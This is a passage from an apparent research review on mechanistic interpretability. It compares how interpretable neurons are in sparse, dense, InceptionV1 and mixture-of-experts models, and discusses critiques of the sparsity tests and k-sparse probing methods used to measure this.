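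The result also depends on analyzing weights individually. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero. If each model had room for a million weights, the sparse one would use about 20,000, of which about 1,900 would have a reliable description. The dense one would use all million, of which about 15,000 would have one, leaving 985,000 that people can't describe, compared with about 18,000 in the sparse model. A function that one sparse weight performs alone may also be spread over many dense weights, each with an effect too small to measure accurately. The sparse model is therefore easier to understand weight by weight, but a dense model might do better if researchers grouped its weights first.

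### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a new sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block (the two kinds of layer in a transformer). Each bridge has an encoder from the dense model to the sparse one, which keeps only the largest values, and a linear decoder in the other direction.

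Training rewards the bridges between the sparse and dense models for predicting each model's activations from the other's. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's output. Model stitching also builds hybrids, but it connects two already trained networks. Here the sparse model trains together with the bridges, so it can learn to resemble the dense one.

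To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, set the channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:", from other lines. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker. In both cases, a direction that was easy to describe in the sparse model affected the dense model's output as expected. Two hand-picked examples can't show how much of the dense model such directions would cover.

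A sparse model may also work differently from the dense model it is supposed to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in an already trained GPT-2 sparse. The sparse model's circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%, which the paper describes as a natural result of reorganising the computation.

The measured overlap between the circuits of dense and sparse models depends on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they listed each circuit's ten most important attention heads and broke ties by a fixed rule, the lists overlapped a lot. When they broke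 ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. A description of the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the dense one, which investigators still have to test by intervening on the dense model.

### InceptionV1 with newer layers

Studies of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) helped persuade researchers that neurons are polysemantic. Some of its neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Superposition became the standard explanation. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original studies and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this explanation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

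Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's deep layers were confusing because of flaws in the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, which suggests that today's better tools aren't the only reason for the difference.

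He also trained the improved design at sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. He found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks used superposition because they had too few neurons, the smaller networks' neurons should have combined unrelated things instead.

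The essay also revisits a well-known 2020 example in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

The main result concerns activations, but it may also apply to what the network relies on. In the original InceptionV1, each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged activations. If the new version computes scores the same way and nearly all of the last layer's neurons are interpretable, its decisions depend almost entirely on interpretable neurons at that layer. People might still not understand how earlier layers compute those neurons' activations, or what the weaker activations mean.

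Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis. The design changes were meant to improve learning, so the new network is probably also more accurate, which makes it hard to tell whether its neurons are clearer because of the design or because it learned the task better. The result also seems to conflict with the 2023 human tests, which found no gain from scale and slightly lower scores for two newer architectures than for GoogLeNet. But those tests sampled neurons from many layers, so they could have missed a large improvement in the last one. A good way to check would be a forced-choice test on the last layers of the original and improved networks, with participants who don't know which is which.

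Other researchers have found evidence that some information in InceptionV1 is spread across neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on its early layers and found that some neurons that had looked uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features. Superposition could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the features aren't aligned with single neurons. The finding doesn't contradict Cammarata's result, which was for the last layer of a different design.

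### Are the neurons clearer, or the tools better?

Cammarata extends his argument to language models with a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles because neurons in many recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He contrasts this with a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

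The 90% figure comes from a newer model and better tools than the 1.7% figure, and it counts each pole separately. A neuron that responds to wine when positive and to tax law when negative would look polysemantic as a whole, but each pole would be clear. The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be before the investigator ignores it, and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Measuring how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects a change in the networks would require applying the same tools and the same definition to both models.

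A new method can also greatly change how interpretable the same network appears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. This undermines one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, although a sparse description is not necessarily meaningful.

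Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons not only by what activates them but also by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs because it activates for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John", since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for understanding a single output, but a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

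They also found that changing a fact in the model's answer usually requires altering many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore rely on interpretable information even when no single neuron is responsible for the answer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts it used, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then described individual neurons, and another model used each description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely contains anything close to the neuron's topic.

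Tigges and colleagues used a harder test to measure reliance. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. This restored 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. The description therefore captured much of what mattered to the output. But they tested only one model, so their results can't show whether its neurons are clearer than those of an older or denser model.

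A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended the sparsity test to 23 models. It measured the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token was about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. An investigator who wants to account for a whole prediction therefore has about 20 times as many neurons to examine in the largest model, even though its smaller share makes it look easier to understand. Neither the share nor the number shows whether the neurons have clear meanings.

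inneratom-ai also found that the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on which neurons the test includes. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. If the test ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12%.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of text and notes that one purpose of studying networks' internals is to anticipate new and harmful behaviour. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text gives little assurance about such behaviour, because a weak activation might matter only on a rare input.

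Even if neurons in language models are as clear as Cammarata thinks, superposition could exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably use superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because compression is more necessary in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, an investigator comparing two models' neurons could reasonably score them directly, but one comparing their residual streams would still need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

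### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes only some of the tokens, so in theory its neurons should be less likely to serve several functions. The crosscoder study of small mixture-of-experts models did not examine what the models' features respond to, but two 2026 studies tested neurons in larger models.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense models, 12 in all, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text. They used a method called k-sparse probing. For each neuron j, they calculated

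aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

One method keeps only the k neurons with the largest values and trains a linear readout to detect a concept from those. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the concept has its own neuron. If performance improves a lot as k increases, the concept is spread over many neurons.

Single neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models often detected a concept almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. The gap was widest at k = 1. Total size can't explain the gap, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token also had more interpretable neurons. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

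However, the comparison gives experts two advantages. The first is that there are more of them to choose from, and so more chances at a high score. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer in a dense model and the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers), while OLMo-7B has only 32 layers.

The other advantage comes from the choice of tokens. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens that the model's router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. This can also affect the score itself. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real cases that the readout finds. The tokens were half positive and half negative before filtering, and on such a sample a readout that always says "yes" has an F1 score of 0.67. But if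 95% of the tokens sent to an expert contain the concept, the same useless readout scores

2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 0.97

The neuron would look nearly perfect even though the router had done all the selecting of inputs. Both advantages probably grow as routing becomes sparser, so they could also explain part of the trend across models.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mixture-of-experts model contains some very clear neurons than that its typical neuron is clearer. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also found that experts did better than dense models in k-sparse probing, with a wide gap at k = 1. It then used a crosscoder to look for features specific to personalised models. In most cases, these features explained less of the ordinary model's activations in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, which suggests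 a cleaner separation. The exception was Mixtral, which the researchers had to compare with a dense model from a different family.

Herbst and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash write a one-sentence description of each whole expert, based on the texts where that expert contributed most to the residual stream. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 when the same model used them to tell the expert's texts from those of other experts. One expert, for example, mainly closed brackets in LaTeX.

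To connect the descriptions to the output, the researchers had Gemini write test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, then checked the sentences by hand. For an expert that completes idioms, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the", which should make the expert promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer on each token, so an expert has little competition once the router has chosen it. A more informative result is that the router didn't choose the expert 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. These results are some evidence that OLMoE relies on describable experts, though removing the experts would test this more directly. They don't show an advantage over dense models, which have no equivalent part to compare.

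In mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. When it replaced the router's groups of tokens in two models with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, which an investigator could also do before examining a dense model. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.
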